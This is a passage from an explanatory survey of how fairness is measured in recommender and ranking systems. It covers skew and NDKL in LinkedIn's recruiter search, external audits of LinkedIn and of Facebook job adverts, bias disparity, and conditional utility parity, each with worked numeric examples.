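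These correlations are not strongly positive, as they should be if active users always got far better recommendations. One likely reason is that the test holds out a single item per user, so active users can't score higher merely by having more items to find. The evidence is only suggestive, because contribution is not the same as activity and results varied a good deal between repeated runs.

Results for language models are harder to compare with those of other audits. Rampisela asks the models for ten films or ten job titles that a user is likely to choose next, which gives a natural cut-off of 10. The job data cover only about 520 people, and some combinations of degree, experience and field contain only ten people, so one extra hit moves the group's hit rate by 0.1. *Stairway to Fairness* (2025) uses similar groups to compare fairness between groups with fairness between individuals.

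*HALF* (2025) adds a gender, ethnicity or age to a request rather than comparing real users. It measures the overlap between the original and new lists using Jaccard similarity, the number of items in both lists divided by the number in either. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, which newer models have since replaced, averaged about 0.5, and *HALF* describes their lists as stable. For two lists of equal length, a similarity of 0.5 means that a third of the items changed. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini scored 0.22 to 0.25 when the prompt described a minor. These figures are not accuracy gaps, because overlap doesn't measure whether the new lists are better or worse for the people concerned.

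### Why accuracy differs between groups

Researchers have tested the usual explanation for accuracy gaps, that a recommender learns less about small groups, by giving each group the same volume of training data. This left most of the gap in place. Ekstrand and colleagues balanced the data by discarding records from the larger group. When Boratto and colleagues repeated this on MovieLens, the gender gap fell by 14% to 23% for the three recommenders with reasonable accuracy. Melchiorre and colleagues instead repeated the smaller group's records and also got slight improvements. More data about women might still help, because neither method adds new information about their tastes. Group size also can't explain why the minority got more accurate recommendations on Last.fm 1K.

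The amount of data per person may better explain the gaps in accuracy. Neophytou and colleagues found that usage strongly predicted accuracy, and Rahmani and colleagues found a small gap between active and inactive users on Last.fm, where the two groups had similar amounts of data. But active users usually have more held-out items as well as more training data. To separate the two effects, an auditor would have to hold out the same number of items for everyone and then delete part of the active users' training history. If their accuracy fell to that of the inactive users, the amount of training data would be the cause.

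A recommender that lists the most popular items is a useful check on both explanations because it ranks items in the same order for everybody. If it is more accurate for men than for women, the reason can't be that it has more information about individual men. On MovieLens 1M, this recommender had a gender gap of 0.035, larger than eight of the other nine in Boratto and colleagues' comparison. So a gap of ordinary size can arise without personalisation. Either the most popular films are closer to men's tastes, or men have more held-out films that a list of popular films could match. On Last.fm 1K, the same method favoured the minority by 0.085, so recommending popular items does not always favour the larger group.

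Users with unusual taste probably get less accurate recommendations too. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that two different algorithms made substantially less accurate predictions for Last.fm users with tastes outside the mainstream than for mainstream users. Accuracy also differed markedly between two subgroups of the non-mainstream listeners, one more open than the other to music from outside its own circle. These gaps make sense for collaborative filtering, which needs other people with overlapping tastes. However, the study measured the average error of predicted ratings, and a recommender can predict ratings badly across the catalogue and still choose a good top ten.

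Most of these causes are hard to separate in the data because usage and taste both differ by gender and age. The effect of the test is easier to isolate because the same lists can be rescored with a different measure, but few of the audits have done this.

### Whether active users should get better lists

Li and colleagues define a fair recommender as one with the same average accuracy for active and inactive users. Inactive users are the great majority, and better recommendations might encourage them to use the site more. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, argue that active users supply the data that everyone's recommendations depend on, and that lowering their accuracy to match other users' gives them less reason to supply it. They propose that groups who contribute more should get accuracy at least as good as groups who contribute less, and that users with similar contributions should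 be treated alike.

A simple model supports the argument about incentives. Each of N identical users contributes an amount of data c, at some personal burden. The recommender's total performance, A(C), grows with the total contribution C, but at a slowing rate. Under equal treatment, each user receives A(C)/N, so someone who contributes more gets back only one Nth of the improvement. If the site instead divides performance in proportion to contribution, each user receives (c/C) × A(C) and also gains a larger share by contributing more. In equilibrium, users contribute more than under equal treatment, and total performance is higher.

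The result is correct for the model, but higher performance does not necessarily make users better off, because they also lose something by contributing. Suppose there are four users, A(C) = √C, and each user loses c²/2 by contributing c. Each contributes 0.16 under equal treatment and 0.58 under proportional treatment. As a group, they would be best off if each contributed 0.40, so the proportional rule leads them to contribute too much.

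The model also assumes that users share a fixed amount of accuracy, but a site can often improve one person's list without making anyone else's worse. Active users' own data also already make their recommendations easier to get right. Neither side has tested on a live site whether people would hold back data because others get equally good lists.

Zhang and colleagues intend the proposal for voluntary feedback, as a complement to the protection of demographic groups. They also want a minimum quality for everyone, since people may be inactive because they are new, have limited access or want privacy. These limits matter because, if women use a service less than men, accuracy that follows contribution will tend to be lower for women, and the site could defend the gap as a reward for activity.

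Another difficulty is that their contribution score counts predictability in a user's favour. It gives equal weight to the number of interactions, how well the model already predicts them, and how strongly they change the model during training. Someone with unusual taste can score lower on the second term than a mainstream user with the same number of interactions, and unusual taste is one of the likely causes of poor recommendations. The third term may offset this, since badly predicted choices tend to change the model more, but the balance depends on the model.

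*Matching Consumer Fairness Objectives & Strategies for RecSys* (Ekstrand, 2022) describes fairness to users as comparable quality of service, among other things, and argues that the aim should come from the specific problem. Accuracy is sometimes the wrong thing to equalise. *When Preference Is Not Enough* (Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues, 2026) questions whether matching what children have consumed before is enough to show that a recommendation is good for them. Somewhat better lists for frequent raters seem easy to defend on a film service that asks adults for voluntary ratings. Similar gaps seem harder to defend on a job site, where the users with the shortest histories may have just lost their jobs.

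## Skew: each group's share of the top k

When a recruiting site ranks people, the usual measure of how a list divides its places among groups is skew, which Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) defined in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* for the tool that recruiters use to search LinkedIn. For a group g and a cut-off k:

Skew@k = ln(g's share of the top k / g's target share)

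Skew is 0 when the group's share equals the target the auditor set for it, negative when the share is below the target and positive when it is above.

In an example from Geyik and colleagues, 32,000 men and 48,000 women qualify for a search, so the targets are 0.4 and 0.6. The top 100 contains 20 men and 80 women.

- Men: ln(0.20 / 0.40) = ln(0.5) = −0.69
- Women: ln(0.80 / 0.60) = ln(1.33) = 0.29

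Raising e to the power of the skew recovers the ratio. For men the ratio is 0.5, so they have half the places the target would give them. The paper gives the men's skew as −0.3, which is the base-10 logarithm of 0.5, although its formula uses the natural logarithm. A reader who took −0.3 for a natural logarithm would conclude that men had 74% of their target.

Because skew uses a logarithm, a group with half its target share has a skew of −0.69, and a group with double its target share has a skew of 0.69. Two groups in the same list can still have skews of different sizes. If women are 20% of the target and 10% of the top 100, their skew is −0.69 but the men's is only 0.12, because the ten places women lose to men are a much smaller fraction of the men's target.

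Skew is undefined for a group with nobody in the top k, because it requires the logarithm of zero. *How Fair is Fairness-aware Representative Ranking and Methods for Fair Ranking* (2021) suggests assigning a large value instead, which makes any average depend on the value chosen. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) drops the logarithm, so that 1 is ideal, and divides the lowest group's ratio by the highest group's. In the example above, that gives 0.5 / 1.33 = 0.375.

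### MinSkew and MaxSkew

Each group has its own skew, so Geyik and colleagues add two summaries. MinSkew@k is the lowest skew of any group, and MaxSkew@k is the highest. In the example they are −0.69 and 0.29.

MinSkew is never above zero. The groups' shares of the list add up to 1, and so do their targets. If every group had more than its target, the shares would add up to more than 1, so at least one group must be at or below target. By the same argument, MaxSkew is never below zero. Both equal zero only when every group is exactly on target.

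The average MinSkew over many searches is therefore negative unless every list matches the target shares exactly. It also doesn't identify the most underrepresented group, which may be men in one search and women in the next.

With more than two groups, MinSkew leaves out a lot of information. *A Versatile Framework for Evaluating Ranked Lists in terms of Group Fairness* (2022) points out that MinSkew and MaxSkew depend only on the worst-placed and best-placed groups. Suppose three age bands have targets of 40%, 30% and 30%. A list that gives them 55%, 30% and 15% has the same MinSkew as one that gives them 70%, 15% and 15%, although two bands get half their target share in the second list and only one does in the first.

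### The target share decides the verdict

Suppose a recruiter's page shows 20 engineers, 5 of them women. The table gives the page's skew under five targets, using invented but plausible shares.

| Basis of the target | Women's target share | Women's Skew@20 | Men's Skew@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's share of the occupation nationally | 0.20 | 0.22 | −0.06 |
| People who meet the search criteria | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
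| A legal quota | 0.40 | −0.47 | 0.22 |
| All members of the site | 0.45 | −0.59 | 0.31 |
| Equal shares | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.41 |

The page is slightly unfair to men, perfectly fair, or very unfair to women, depending on the row. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2023) argues that skew is strongly normative, because computing it requires first stating what share each group ought to have.

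Geyik and colleagues connect two of these choices to the standards from the first section. Taking the target from all candidates, whatever the search, corresponds to demographic parity, while taking it from qualified candidates corresponds to equal opportunity, because each group then has the same fraction of its qualified members in the top k. They also allow the target to come from a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment. *They're All Doctors* (2024), a study of image search, uses equal shares. That is easier to defend for pictures of "a doctor" than for a list of job candidates, since an image search has no pool of applicants to represent.

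LinkedIn based the target for its recruiter search on the people who meet the search criteria. Geyik and colleagues argue that this is simple to explain, and that a recruiter who has looked up the gender balance of a talent pool will find the same balance in the results. *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, a 2025 study of people involved in recruitment, also suggests measuring skew against the pool of available candidates.

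Real data show how much the choice matters. Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) audited LinkedIn's search from outside in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*. When they compared the top ranks with national workforce statistics, white candidates were under-represented in nearly all of their general job-title searches. When they used the make-up of the top 200 results instead, neither white candidates nor everyone else came out consistently behind. (They inferred race from names, so the labels are rough.)

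### When "qualified" carries its own bias

LinkedIn treats anyone who matches the search as qualified, which is convenient but may hide unfairness in who counts as qualified. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* (Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical recruiter who gets a list of 80 men and 20 women for a job where women are 20% of the qualified people. Skew is zero for both groups, even though women may have faced barriers to getting the qualifications, or the requirements may be so narrow that they exclude women who could do the job equally well.

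Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues reply that raising women above 20% would mean treating candidates differently because of their gender, which conflicts with equal treatment. They want the ranking model to treat equally qualified people alike, and they leave the shortage of qualified women to other features of the product. One of these is the "diversity nudge", which Thier (2022) describes in *Corporate America is still too male*. When a recruiter's search returns an unbalanced pool, a notice shows the ratio of men to women and suggests skills, locations and companies that would even it out. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues concede that equal treatment on its own may only preserve the status quo, and call this a conscious choice.

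This is a reasonable division of labour for a company, but skew still misses changes in the pool. If a recruiter adds a requirement for ten years of unbroken employment and the pool falls from 30% women to 15%, a list that matches the pool has zero skew both before and after. An auditor can at least publish the target share next to the skew, so that readers see the 15% as well as the 0. The nudges may not reach everyone, since Behzad and colleagues saw none in any of their searches.

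### Checking every prefix of the list

Skew@10 is the same whatever order the ten people are in, though recruiters look harder at the first few. Geyik and colleagues therefore define a further measure, normalised discounted cumulative KL-divergence (NDKL), that takes in every prefix of the list: the first place, the first two places, the first three, and so on. For the prefix of length i:

dᵢ = the sum over groups of share × ln(share / target share)

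NDKL = [the sum over i of dᵢ / log₂(i + 1)] / [the sum over i of 1 / log₂(i + 1)]

The quantity dᵢ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. It equals the average of the groups' skews at i, weighted by their actual shares, and is never negative. The logarithm in the denominator gives early prefixes more weight.

In a list of ten with a target of half men and half women, NDKL is 0.16 if men and women alternate and 0.48 if five men come before five women. Skew@10 is zero in both cases, so NDKL detects a difference in order that skew@10 misses. NDKL is also 0.48 if the five women come first, because it measures the size of an imbalance but not which group is disadvantaged.

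NDKL also has an ideal value of 0 that no list with two groups can reach, because the person in first place belongs to only one of them. Even the alternating list therefore scores 0.16. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* adds that surpluses and shortfalls at different ranks do not cancel out. If women are below their target share in the first ten places but above it in the first thirty, the later surplus makes NDKL worse, although one could see it as compensation.

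A simpler test on every prefix uses whole people. Geyik and colleagues require that, for every k up to the end of the list, each group has at least its target share times k, rounded down. With a target of 40%, a list must include one woman by third place, two by fifth, three by eighth and four by tenth. They call a ranking infeasible if it breaks this rule anywhere, and their infeasibility index counts the prefixes at which some group falls short. (A companion count adds up the groups that fall short at each prefix.)

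Suppose the four women in a top ten are in places 4, 5, 9 and 10. Skew@10 is zero, but the list has too few women at two cut-offs, with none in the first three places and only two in the first eight, so the index is 2. The rule allows very small groups to be left out of the top places, since a target of 10% does not require any group members in the first nine.

Verma and colleagues describe three similar, earlier measures by Yang and Stoyanovich. Each compares a protected group's share of the top 10, top 20 and so on with its share of the whole population, and gives later cut-offs less weight. One uses the difference in shares. Another uses the ratio of protected to unprotected members, which is meaningful only if the protected group is a minority. The third uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and NDKL developed directly from it.

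FA\*IR, a re-ranking method by Zehlike and colleagues, also sets a minimum for each prefix, but derives it from a significance test. It allows any shortfall that could easily arise if each place were filled at random at the target rate. With a target of 40%, the top ten would then include two or fewer women 17% of the time, and one or none 5% of the time. A test at the 5% level therefore accepts two women in the top ten, whereas the rounding rule requires four. FA\*IR suits an auditor looking for evidence of bias in the process that made the list, while the rounding rule suits a site that has promised recruiters a certain balance on the page.

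### LinkedIn's live test

LinkedIn made such a promise in 2018. If a search matched 6,500 engineers and 40% of them were women, each page of results would show 40% women, according to *LinkedIn launches new tools and upgrades products* (2018) in the trade magazine Recruiter.

Geyik and colleagues report the experiment behind the launch. For three weeks in 2018, a random half of LinkedIn Recruiter's hundreds of thousands of users got re-ranked results. The other half got candidates in order of the model's scores, which estimate the chance of a successful hire. The target for each search was the gender balance of everyone who met the search criteria. LinkedIn inferred each candidate's gender.

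The re-ranking algorithm, DetGreedy, fills the list one place at a time. If a gender is about to fall below its minimum (the target rounded down), the next place goes to that gender's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise it goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any gender that has not yet reached its maximum (the target rounded up). If each group has enough candidates, the algorithm never breaks the rule with two or three groups, but it can with four or more because two groups may need the same place.

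| Result | Score order | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that satisfy the rule at every prefix | 33% | 95% |
| Average MinSkew@100 | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent by recruiters | – | No significant change (within 1%) |
| Messages that candidates accepted | – | No significant change (within 1%) |

They found similar improvements in MinSkew at cut-offs of 25 and 50, and LinkedIn then extended the re-ranking to all Recruiter users.

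If the logarithms are natural, a MinSkew of −0.259 means that the worse-off gender had about 77% of its target, and −0.011 means about 99%. If the experiment used base 10, as the printed example does, −0.259 means only 55%. The final figure of −0.011 is close to what rounding alone would produce, since a group half a place short of a target of 45 has a skew of −0.011 in natural logarithms.

The algorithm enforces the same rule that the test checks, so the fairness results mainly show that the software worked. The 33% figure is more informative, because it means that two thirds of ordinary searches broke the rule somewhere in the list.

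Recruiters sent messages about as often after the lists were balanced as before, and candidates accepted them about as often, which suggests that balancing did not make the lists worse. But the published counts are totals for all candidates, so they don't show whether recruiters contacted more women once the lists included more of them.

### The outside audit

Behzad and colleagues tested the same search tool without LinkedIn's help. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they ran 78 searches from New York and recorded about 26,000 candidates, whose gender they inferred from first names. They estimated average MinSkew at the end of each of the first four pages, with 25 people per page.

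| Cut-off | Average MinSkew | Worse-off gender's share of its target |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.360 | 70% |
| 50 | −0.278 | 76% |
| 75 | −0.247 | 78% |
| 100 | −0.213 | 81% |

All four averages are significantly below the −0.011 that LinkedIn reported. In the searches where the auditors could see almost the whole pool, women usually had the lowest skew.

However, the test only rejects the idea that the lists are as balanced as LinkedIn's re-ranked lists of 2018. Lists in random order would fail it as well. When Behzad and colleagues shuffled the candidates, women's average skew was −0.105 at k = 25 and −0.072 at k = 100, and MinSkew must be at least that low. (Averages of a logarithm over short lists fall below zero even without bias.)

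The comparison between women and men is better evidence of a tilt. In searches written for specific positions, the average skew at k = 25 was −0.144 for women and 0.040 for men. In searches for general job titles, the figures were −0.253 and 0.012. In the shuffled lists, both genders were below zero and closer together. By k = 100, women's average in the specific searches was −0.090, close to the shuffled figure, so any tilt is mainly in the first page or two of results.

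The audit can't show whether LinkedIn's re-ranking had failed. Behzad and colleagues used Recruiter Lite, a cheaper version of LinkedIn Recruiter that hides the identity of anyone more than three connections away from the account holder, and they left those people out. If LinkedIn had balanced the full list, it could still look unbalanced without them. The auditors reply that Recruiter Lite customers can't view or contact the hidden people either, so the visible list is the one that matters. They also noticed dips and peaks in skew at page boundaries, which suggests that LinkedIn still adjusts the lists in some way.

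In searches repeated over five days, women in the top 25 on the first day were about 7 percentage points more likely than men to have dropped out of it on a later day. Skew measured on any single day would not show this difference, and the share of women can stay constant even when different women appear in the top 25.

A newer audit, *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (2026), measures effects on individuals rather than skew. It compares how search models rank the feminine and masculine versions of otherwise matching candidate profiles. With one model in French, the two top tens had an overlap of 0.20, or about three shared entries. With a smaller model, there was no overlap in French or German, while in Dutch the wording changed no ranks. Another model moved French profiles by an average of 162 places, with almost no overall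 advantage to either gender. That model could score as fair on a measure of group shares, even though a candidate's rank would depend heavily on a grammatical ending.

### Skew in code-reviewer recommendation

Researchers have also applied skew to other systems that recommend people, such as those that can suggest which programmers should check a proposed change to a large software project. In *A First Look at Fairness of Machine Learning Based Code Reviewer Recommendation*, Mohajer, Belle and colleagues (2023) tested two such systems, CORMS and RevFinder, on four open-source projects. They used women's share of each project's reviewers as the target share. The table gives women's average skew.

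| Project | Women among reviewers | CORMS, k = 4 | CORMS, k = 10 | RevFinder, k = 4 | RevFinder, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSSW | 9 of 18 | 0.01 | −0.19 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| GetSentry | 6 of 70 | −1.82 | −0.01 | −1.48 | −0.03 |
| Node.js | 5 of 33 | −1.79 | −0.73 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Shopify | 17 of 165 | −1.41 | −0.90 | −2.03 | −1.83 |

The results in the table vary by project. RevFinder slightly favours women on Node.js, and both systems are close to the target on GetSentry at k = 10. Mohajer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that both systems are unfair on all four projects, and that men get 7.25% more recommendations than their numbers warrant. The 7.25% comes from a different measure, the difference between men's and women's shares of the list, so men's own share exceeds its target by only about half as much.

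The large negative values also need careful interpretation because many lists of four contain no women. The skew for women in those lists is minus infinity, so the averages must include some finite substitute.

Applying LinkedIn's DetGreedy algorithm to these lists gave mixed results, and much of the pattern is explained by how it rounds down each group's minimum number of places. On BSSW, where women are half of the reviewers, it brought skew to 0.01 at every cut-off. On the other three projects, the minimum for women is zero in a list of four or six, so the algorithm does not have to include any. In a list of ten, the minimum rises to one on Node.js and Shopify, and CORMS's skew moved from −0.73 to −0.31 on Node.js and from −0.90 to 0.26 on Shopify. On GetSentry the minimum is still zero at k = 10, and the lists did not improve. The exception is RevFinder on Shopify, where skew barely moved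 (−1.83 to −1.77) although the minimum was one woman, perhaps because RevFinder had seldom suggested any women who could be moved up.

Skew also depends on the choice of target. Women are half of BSSW's reviewers but account for 67% of its review records. If the target were their share of records instead of their share of reviewers, their skew under CORMS at k = 10 would fall from −0.19 to about −0.48. On Shopify, where women are 10% of reviewers and account for 6% of records, the same change would make the lists look fairer.

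## Differences in what user groups are shown

Skew describes how the places in a list of people are divided between groups. When men and women receive the lists instead, an auditor can make a similar comparison of the contents, for example by checking whether women see as many management jobs as men and see them as near the top. The auditor needs the lists, a group label for each user and a category for each item.

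### Exposure and category shares

Exposure is the attention an item can expect at its rank. To calculate it, the auditor gives each rank a weight no larger than that of the rank above, then scales the weights to add up to 1. A common choice is the NDCG weight, 1 / log₂(rank + 1), with zero for ranks after k. At k = 10, first place has 22% of the list's exposure, second place 14% and tenth place 6%.

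A category's share of a group's top k is the number of places it fills in that group's lists, divided by all the places in them. Its share of exposure is the same ratio with each place counted by its weight. Suppose every top ten on a job site contains three management posts, in places 1 to 3 for men and 8 to 10 for women. Management posts fill 30% of the places for both groups, but they have 47% of the exposure in men's lists and 20% in women's.

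The size of that gap depends on the weights. If the weight is 1 / rank, the figures become 63% and 11%. If all ten places have equal weight, exposure is the same as category share and the gap disappears. Equal weights suit a site where people read all ten listings before applying, and steep weights suit one where most people stop after two or three. Auditors often use logarithmic weights by convention, without checking how far down the list users read.

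### Bias disparity

Women and men may see different jobs because they have looked for different jobs. Mansoury, Burke and colleagues (2019), in *Bias Disparity in Collaborative Recommendation*, therefore compare each group's lists with its own past. They start from the preference ratio, which is a category's share of the group's recorded interactions, and divide it by the category's share of the catalogue to get the group's bias towards that category. They calculate the same quantity for the recommended lists, and then:

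bias disparity = (bias in the lists − bias in the record) / bias in the record

The category's share of the catalogue cancels out, so bias disparity is the category's share of the lists divided by its share of the record, minus 1.

| Management jobs | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Share of past applications | 20% | 30% |
| Share of top-ten lists | 15% | 39% |
| Bias disparity | −0.25 | 0.30 |

In this invented example, the recommender widened the difference between the groups from 10 percentage points to 24. Lists with 20% management jobs for women and 30% for men would bring both bias disparities to zero but keep the original 10-point difference. If everyone's lists had 25%, the difference would be zero, but bias disparity would be 0.25 for women and −0.17 for men. An auditor can't require zero for both the difference and the bias disparities unless the two groups behaved alike in the past.

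Mansoury and colleagues applied the measure to 1,355 users and 1,272 businesses on the review site Yelp, using ten-item recommendation lists. Users' genders were inferred from their names. The algorithms were compared at settings that gave similar accuracy, measured by NDCG, because disparity may vary with accuracy. Among the nearest-neighbour methods, one that also used people's friendships on the site had the lowest disparity in five of men's ten favourite categories and six of women's.

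They also measured how differently men's and women's lists departed from their histories, averaged over all categories. Random recommendations showed less disparity than the other algorithms they tested. Useless lists can therefore have low disparity, so an auditor should report accuracy alongside it.

### Equal accuracy with unequal categories

Unlike category shares, accuracy measures count only relevant items, but they usually combine all categories. Two groups can therefore have the same overall accuracy even when each gets poor recommendations for a different kind of job.

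Suppose a site tests its recommender on 1,000 women and 1,000 men, with one held-out vacancy each. In both groups, half of these vacancies are managerial and half are administrative.

| Found in the top ten | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Managerial vacancies | 100 of 500 (20%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
| Administrative vacancies | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| All vacancies (HR@10) | 400 of 1,000 (0.40) | 400 of 1,000 (0.40) |

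Men and women have the same overall hit rate, even though the site recommends the right managerial job to women a third as often as to men. Its poor recommendations to men who want administrative work offset this difference in the overall rate, but they don't help women who want managerial jobs.

Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *Hidden Disparities in Ranking*, define two conditions that separate these cases. Both start from a user's utility, which is the exposure a ranking gives to the user's relevant items, divided by the most exposure any ranking could give them:

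- U = exposure of the user's relevant items / largest possible exposure of those items
- U꜀ = exposure of the user's relevant items in category c / the same largest possible exposure

With the logarithmic weights above, U is NDCG@k. With equal weights and one held-out item, U is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, so the average of U is the hit rate in the table.

Utility parity holds when the average of U is the same for both user groups. Conditional utility parity holds when the average of U꜀ is the same for both groups in every category. A user's category utilities add up to U, so conditional utility parity guarantees utility parity, but not the reverse. In the table, utility parity holds even though managerial jobs contribute 0.10 to women's average utility and 0.30 to men's, because administrative jobs contribute 0.30 to women's and 0.10 to men's.

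Taturyan and colleagues prove that each condition is equivalent to a kind of stability. Let s be the share of women among the site's users. In the example:

average managerial utility = 0.30 − 0.20 × s

Average managerial utility changes linearly with the share of women among users, and the slope is the gap between women and men. If that share rises from 30% to 70%, average managerial utility falls from 0.24 to 0.16, even though the software and the overall average of 0.40 stay the same. A site that monitored only the overall average would miss the decline.

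### A simulated job site

Taturyan and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated job site, where the right answer is known. The site had 8,000 users, 40% of them women, and 300 offers split equally among managerial, administrative and other jobs. Users' true interests did not depend on gender, so a perfect ranking would have no gender gap in any category.

With probability β, the simulation then left a woman's interest in a managerial offer, or a man's interest in an administrative one, out of the record. Taturyan and colleagues trained ranking models on the remaining data, without using gender as an input, and scored the lists against true interests with NDCG@20.

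The overall gap stayed close to zero at every level of β up to 0.75, but women's results on managerial offers and men's on administrative offers got steadily worse as β rose. At β = 0.5, the researchers also varied the share of women among new users from 10% to 90%. Overall utility did not depend on that share, but utility for managerial and administrative offers moved by about 20% in opposite directions.

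The simulation damages the two records equally, so the gaps cancel out by design. It shows that large category gaps can exist despite overall parity, but not how often this happens on real sites. It also scores the lists against true interests, which no real site has on record.

### Levelling down

Taturyan and colleagues try to close the gaps by mixing existing ranking models. For each list, the site picks one of the models at random, with probabilities chosen to maximise utility while keeping every category's gap within a limit. On the simulated site, this worked only by picking a model that orders offers at random more often, and both women and men got worse lists.

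Levelling down means closing a gap by making results worse, without improving them for the group that was behind. As with gaps in hit rate, the size of the gap does not show whether this has happened. To address this, Taturyan and colleagues propose setting a target utility for each category, as a fraction of what an ordinary ranking model achieves. When they set the targets at 90% or more on the simulated site, the method fell back on a single model and the gaps remained. With lower targets, utility fell roughly in proportion and the largest gap shrank faster. The site still has to decide how much accuracy to give up, but it can see how much it would lose.

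They then compared the method with ITFR (2024) and CatFAIR (2025) on MovieLens data, using 5,018 users (28% of them women) and 1,280 films from six genres. The latest 20% of each user's ratings counted as relevant. ITFR changes the training weights so that a recall-based measure is similar for every pairing of a user group with a genre. CatFAIR penalises differences in each genre's share of men's and women's top-k lists, whether or not the users want the films.

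Compared with the models they started from, all three methods narrowed the largest gap between women and men, but they had very different effects within genres.

| Method | What happened within genres |
|---|---|
| Conditional utility parity, targets at 90% | The gap narrowed in every genre, and each genre's utility changed by less than 10% |
| ITFR | Utility fell by 21% for science fiction and rose by 51% for horror, where the gap widened |
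| CatFAIR | Gaps closed in romance and children's films because women's utility fell, by half in the case of romance |

CatFAIR's result for romance is an example of levelling down. Romances are 40% of the relevant films for women and 28% for men. Giving romances the same share of everyone's lists removed many films that women went on to rate, so the gap could close without any gain for men.

Taturyan and colleagues also ran their own method without targets. It reached the same overall utility and the same largest gap, but the less well-served group lost much more utility in the worst-affected genre. Two versions of a recommender can thus look identical in a summary of accuracy and fairness while one of them is much worse for some users. (The three methods start from different base models, of which theirs was the most accurate, so the percentages in the table are changes from different starting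 points.)

Conditional utility parity also has a weakness when tastes differ. Even a perfect recommender, which puts each user's relevant films at the top, would fail the test by about 0.12, because roughly 40% of women's utility and 28% of men's would come from romances.

Taturyan and colleagues acknowledge that a gap may partly reflect how often each group is interested in a category. They describe an alternative, close to equal opportunity, that includes only the users interested in the category and divides their utility by the best result possible within it. A perfect recommender passes this version. However, the category figures no longer add up to overall utility, so parity in every category no longer guarantees parity overall. An auditor who uses this version also needs to report the overall gap.

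### Matching lists or following tastes

These measures reflect different views of how a site should treat its users. CatFAIR penalises differences between men's and women's lists, whereas bias disparity penalises departures from each group's past behaviour. Identical lists for men and women would therefore be ideal under CatFAIR but penalised under bias disparity.

Deldjoo, Anelli and colleagues (2019), in *Recommender Systems Fairness Evaluation via Generalized Cross Entropy*, argue that fairness need not mean equality and should follow merits and needs. In their framework, the auditor states a fair distribution and measures the distance from it. With p as each group's actual share of the benefit and q as its fair share, the version they use comes to:

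unfairness = ½ × (the sum over groups of p² / q, minus 1)

Suppose a site's free users receive 3 of the 10 relevant recommendations and its paying users receive 7. Unfairness is 0.08 if the fair split is half and half, but only 0.0025 if the fair split gives paying users two thirds. The result depends largely on which split the auditor chose beforehand, just as skew depends on the target share. The framework makes that choice visible, but offers no way to decide whether women's lists should contain as many management jobs as men's.

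The best argument for following users' tastes is that ignoring those tastes makes lists worse, as the romance results show. A person's history is good evidence of what they enjoy, especially when items are easy to try and the person has had a wide choice. If a film site shows women more romances because those women have watched more of them, it is hard to identify anyone the site has wronged.

The same argument is much weaker when the record poorly reflects what people want. On the simulated job site, managerial offers make up about a third of both women's and men's true interests. But at β = 0.5, the record omits half of women's managerial interests and half of men's administrative ones, so managerial offers make up about 20% of women's recorded interests and 40% of men's. A recommender that copied those shares would have a bias disparity of zero, because the measure compares recommendations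 with the record and so can detect exaggerated patterns but not errors in the record itself.

Real records can mislead in similar ways. Women can't apply for vacancies the site never showed them, and some may not apply where they expect to be rejected. A group's history is also weak evidence about any one member. If women on average have applied for few management jobs, that is no reason to withhold those jobs from a woman who has managed a team for ten years. A site is most likely to use such averages for new users with no history.

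For jobs, equal shares for all men and all women are a crude standard of fairness, and past clicks are unreliable. It is more informative to compare equally qualified men and women and check whether gender still makes a difference, as one group of researchers did with job adverts.

### Testing job adverts from outside

An employer who advertises on Facebook chooses an eligible audience, and the platform's algorithm decides who in that audience sees the advert. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* describes this as a second round of targeting without the advertiser's knowledge. Outsiders can study it by buying adverts and reading the platform's report on who saw them. They can only compare the audience an advert reached with the audience it could have reached, because computing hit rate or NDCG would require access to the ranking behind each decision.

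The campaign group Global Witness has run such tests in several countries. Its adverts linked to real vacancies on the job site Indeed and used gender-neutral images and wording. The table combines British results reported by Arab News in 2021, results from a later round in six countries reported by Ekklesia, and French results from Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026), the annual report of France's equality body.

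| Where | Advert mostly shown to men | Advert mostly shown to women |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Mechanic (96% men), pilot (75%) | Nursery nurse (95% women), psychologist (77%) |
| Six countries together | Mechanic (90.9%) | Preschool teacher (78.6%) |
| Netherlands | Chef (79%) | Receptionist (97%) |
| France | Pilot (85%) | Childcare post (94%) |

These percentages describe the audience. Comparing men's and women's chances of seeing an advert also requires a baseline, the share of women among eligible users. If half the eligible users were women, a man was 24 times as likely as a woman to see the British mechanic advert and three times as likely to see the pilot advert. If 40% of the people online that week were women, the ratios fall to 16 and 2. So the baseline matters more for moderate results than for extreme ones.

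The same platform sent one advert overwhelmingly to men and another overwhelmingly to women. Innocent explanations, such as men spending more time on the site or other advertisers bidding more for women's attention, cannot account for this because they would affect all adverts alike. But a test of single adverts cannot show whether the algorithm was responding to gender itself, to people's interests or to their qualifications, since more men than women are trained mechanics.

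Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for discrimination in algorithms delivering job ads*, designed a test that holds qualifications constant. They bought pairs of adverts at the same time for jobs with the same requirements at companies whose workforces differ in gender makeup. One pair sought delivery drivers for Domino's, whose drivers are more often men, and for Instacart, whose drivers are more often women. Both adverts face the same users and competing advertisers, so if qualifications alone determined delivery, they would reach the same proportion of women.

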